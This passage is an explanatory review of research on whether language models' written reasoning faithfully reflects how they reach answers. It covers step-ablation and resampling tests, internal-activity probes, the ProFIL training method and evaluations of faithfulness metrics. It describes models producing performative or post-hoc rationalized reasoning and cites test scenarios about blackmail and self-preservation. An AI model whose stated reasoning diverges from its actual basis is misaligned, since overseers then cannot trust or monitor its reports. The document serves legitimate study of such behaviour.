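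The score can still miss steps that matter. The model has to answer immediately after the step being tested, so an opening step such as 13 − 9 = 4 may score low even if later steps depend on it. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average. Both halves of the test can also miss a repeated line. If the text states twice that the first bracket is 4, altering the second statement has no effect while the first is intact. When the earlier numbers are altered, the second bracket is wrong too, so the model can't reach 24 whether or not the second statement is altered.

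Removing many steps together guards better against redundancy, because one step can't make up for the loss of another if both are gone. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions, and the model kept most of its accuracy when it answered from the rest. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. Most of the low-scoring steps were apparently unnecessary even as a group, although the model may have redone some of the missing work internally.

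They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 solutions shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper calls this a 66 percent reduction, but it is 33 percent.

Another experiment suggests that a model's internal state differs when it uses a step and when it ignores one. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference in a model's activity between high- and low-scoring steps, then added that difference to its activity on an altered step it had been ignoring. On one set of competition problems, this made the distilled Qwen model switch from a right to a wrong answer in 55 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for a random change of the same size.

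### Text the model would not have written

Altered reasoning steps often look odd. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a correct trigonometric check becomes a string of false equations with unexplained powers of sin *x*. A model may ignore such a step because it detects the errors, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that it would also ignore a plausible altered step.

*Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of replacing sentences in a model's reasoning, using scenarios in which the model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other models had effects close to zero. Resampling, in which the model itself writes a new continuation from the same point, had much larger effects. For some kinds of sentence, it reduced the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100 percent. Resampling sentences about self-preservation had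 little effect, so the method doesn't make every sentence look important.

How well the test works also depends on the role of the altered step. Shen and colleagues found that planting mistakes in the reasoning detected unfaithfulness fairly well in mathematics, where each line tends to depend on the one before. It worked poorly on many factual questions, where the altered step was often peripheral.

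### Reading the answer from internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's activity so far, which of four options it would eventually choose. The paper compared the probes with the answers the model gave when forced to answer early, and with a monitor, another language model that read the text and reported whether the text had indicated an answer yet. It studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss.

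On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty mattered less.

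Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. This category is broader than rationalization. The monitor could name an answer only after the text indicated one, so a model that tested a strong hunch without stating it would also count as performative.

Their study of backtracking and sudden realizations gives some idea of how often the model's doubts are real. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. These responses had 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract says that these changes occur "almost exclusively" when beliefs shift, which is too strong for a difference of this size. The written change also did not consistently come before or after the internal one.

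The probe also gives a rough measure of how much the later text contributed to accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95 percent confidence cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. If the later text had contributed nothing, stopping early would not have lowered accuracy. Some of the 3 percent loss may be errors that the model would have caught by checking, though the probe's own mistakes could also account for it.

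### Training against text after the answer

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, turned a probe of this kind into a training method, Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning, or ProFIL. They first cut a model's solutions after every step and forced an answer. The commitment point, c, is the earliest step at which the forced answer is correct. In a solution with T steps, the share of "theater" is

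$$\frac{T - c}{\max(T - 1,\, 1)}$$

A ten-step solution with its commitment point at step 4 has a share of 6/9, or 0.67. Parekh and Goyal trained a probe to recognize steps after the commitment point from the original model's activity, then froze the probe and the model. During GRPO training, the frozen model processes each new attempt and the probe scores it. If the average score is too high, the attempt earns no reward and has no direct influence on the update. In effect, ProFIL withholds the path label from a successful attempt when too much of it seems to come after the commitment point.

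The table compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO at the end of training. "Flagged" is the percentage of responses that the probe classed as theater. For tool use, it is the average percentage of planning passages that the probe classed as theater.

| Task | Flagged, GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
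| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Tool use | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Only the drop in flagged programming responses is clearly larger than chance would explain. In mathematics, the reported reduction of about 100 percent was a drop from three flagged responses out of 500 to none. Parekh and Goyal's main table gives the best programming accuracy during training, which rose from 30 to 37 percent. In the final models, accuracy fell instead, though only by about four problems out of 131. Each method was trained only once, so it remains unclear whether ProFIL helps or harms accuracy.

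There is better evidence that theater itself fell. GPT-4.1 read programming responses without seeing the probe's scores and rated 49 percent of them faithful after ordinary training and 73 percent after ProFIL. Penalizing length made programming responses even shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4 percent, so ProFIL did more than shorten the text.

ProFIL's definition of theater, however, includes honest checking. Parekh and Goyal point out that the method preserves self-correction, because a solution that goes from a wrong answer to a right one reaches its commitment point only at the correction. But if the first answer is right, every later check counts as theater, including one that would have caught a mistake, even though whether the answer is right isn't known before the check. A lucky guess also sets the commitment point, so if the model then works the problem out properly, that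 work counts as theater too.

The definition also complicates their finding that theater is a "confidence ritual". Ordinary GRPO responses with the most theater were right about 33 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for those with the least. The probe's labels bias the result toward this pattern, because only a solution that reaches the right answer at some point can have a commitment point.

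### How well the measures recognize known cases

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that no measure of faithfulness can serve as a gold standard when the model's reasoning is unknown. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, addressed this problem by changing what a model believes. For example, they might tell one copy that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. If asked whether she is a singer, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. An explanation that says she is a researcher would be faithful for the first copy but not for the second.

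A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and a coin flip would do so half the time. None of the seven measures beat that baseline for both models on all four tasks. On questions like the one about Rihanna, the measure that cuts the explanation short ranked the pair correctly 75 percent of the time for a Qwen model but only 42 percent for a Gemma model. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models react to truncated text because it is unusual, whatever it contains. The benchmark is also weakened because the models didn't always adopt the planted beliefs, especially in a task about capital cities.

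Some measures even rank unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested a common measure against expert labels that Shen and colleagues had collected. The measure removes each reasoning step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. It assumes that larger changes indicate faithful reasoning. Given one faithful and one unfaithful response, it scored the faithful one higher only 35 percent of the time. Among correct answers, the average change was 0.230 for reasoning that experts considered faithful and 0.405 for reasoning they considered post hoc.

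Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its answer barely changes, while a model that can't solve it has only the written argument to rely on. The result held when they replaced expert opinion with a more direct criterion: the model had first got the problem wrong, then reached the right answer after a hint it never mentioned. But the comparison cases were problems the model could already solve, which favours the same result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar reversal when it compared two models by how often they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer.

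The removal scores and the experts' judgments differ partly because they reflect different meanings of faithfulness. A removal test measures how much the model relies on its written reasoning, much like Yu and colleagues' causal importance score, while the experts judged whether the text looked like a genuine account of the reasoning. So neither a high nor a low removal score establishes whether the reasoning is honest.

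How well automatic measures detect unfaithful reasoning also depends on whether the model's answer is right. On right answers, the better measures distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning 63 to 67 percent of the time, although two of the three did so only after Angdembay and colleagues reversed their direction. On wrong answers, none did detectably better than chance. Wrong answers accounted for most of the unfaithful reasoning, 69 percent under the current labels or 52 percent under an earlier version.

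Other methods can also be used on wrong answers. A language model that read the full response ranked 68 percent of pairs correctly when the answer was wrong, compared with 83 percent when it was right. On wrong answers, a probe reached 67 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but was not reliable for Qwen2.5 7B. Weaker detection on wrong answers matters less for outcome rewards than for Chain of Preference Optimization, which can also reward steps that lead to wrong answers.

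### An early answer that can change and one that cannot

Suppose two models have to calculate (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). If stopped after the first line, both answer 30, and a probe also detects 30 in their internal activity. When allowed to continue, both write 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. One then changes its answer to 24, so its written work was an honest check. The other still answers 30, so it is rationalizing, even though its steps contradict its answer.

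The two models differ in whether they change their answer when the written work disagrees with it. An early-answer test can't detect this difference if it stops before the disagreement, and neither can a probe that reads only the activity up to that point.

Boppana and colleagues give a real example of a check that worked. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would output in Python 3. The probe's prediction was option B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved away from B.

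Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in a model's earlier steps and left its later check correct, so that the two disagreed. In one example, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the check and gave the wrong answer.

Without a disagreement, performative reasoning and an honest check can look identical. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 percent confident in option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues consider this likely to be performative, but it could also be an honest check that found nothing wrong. To tell which, they would have to resample one of those passes until it favoured another option, then see whether the model still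 chose B.
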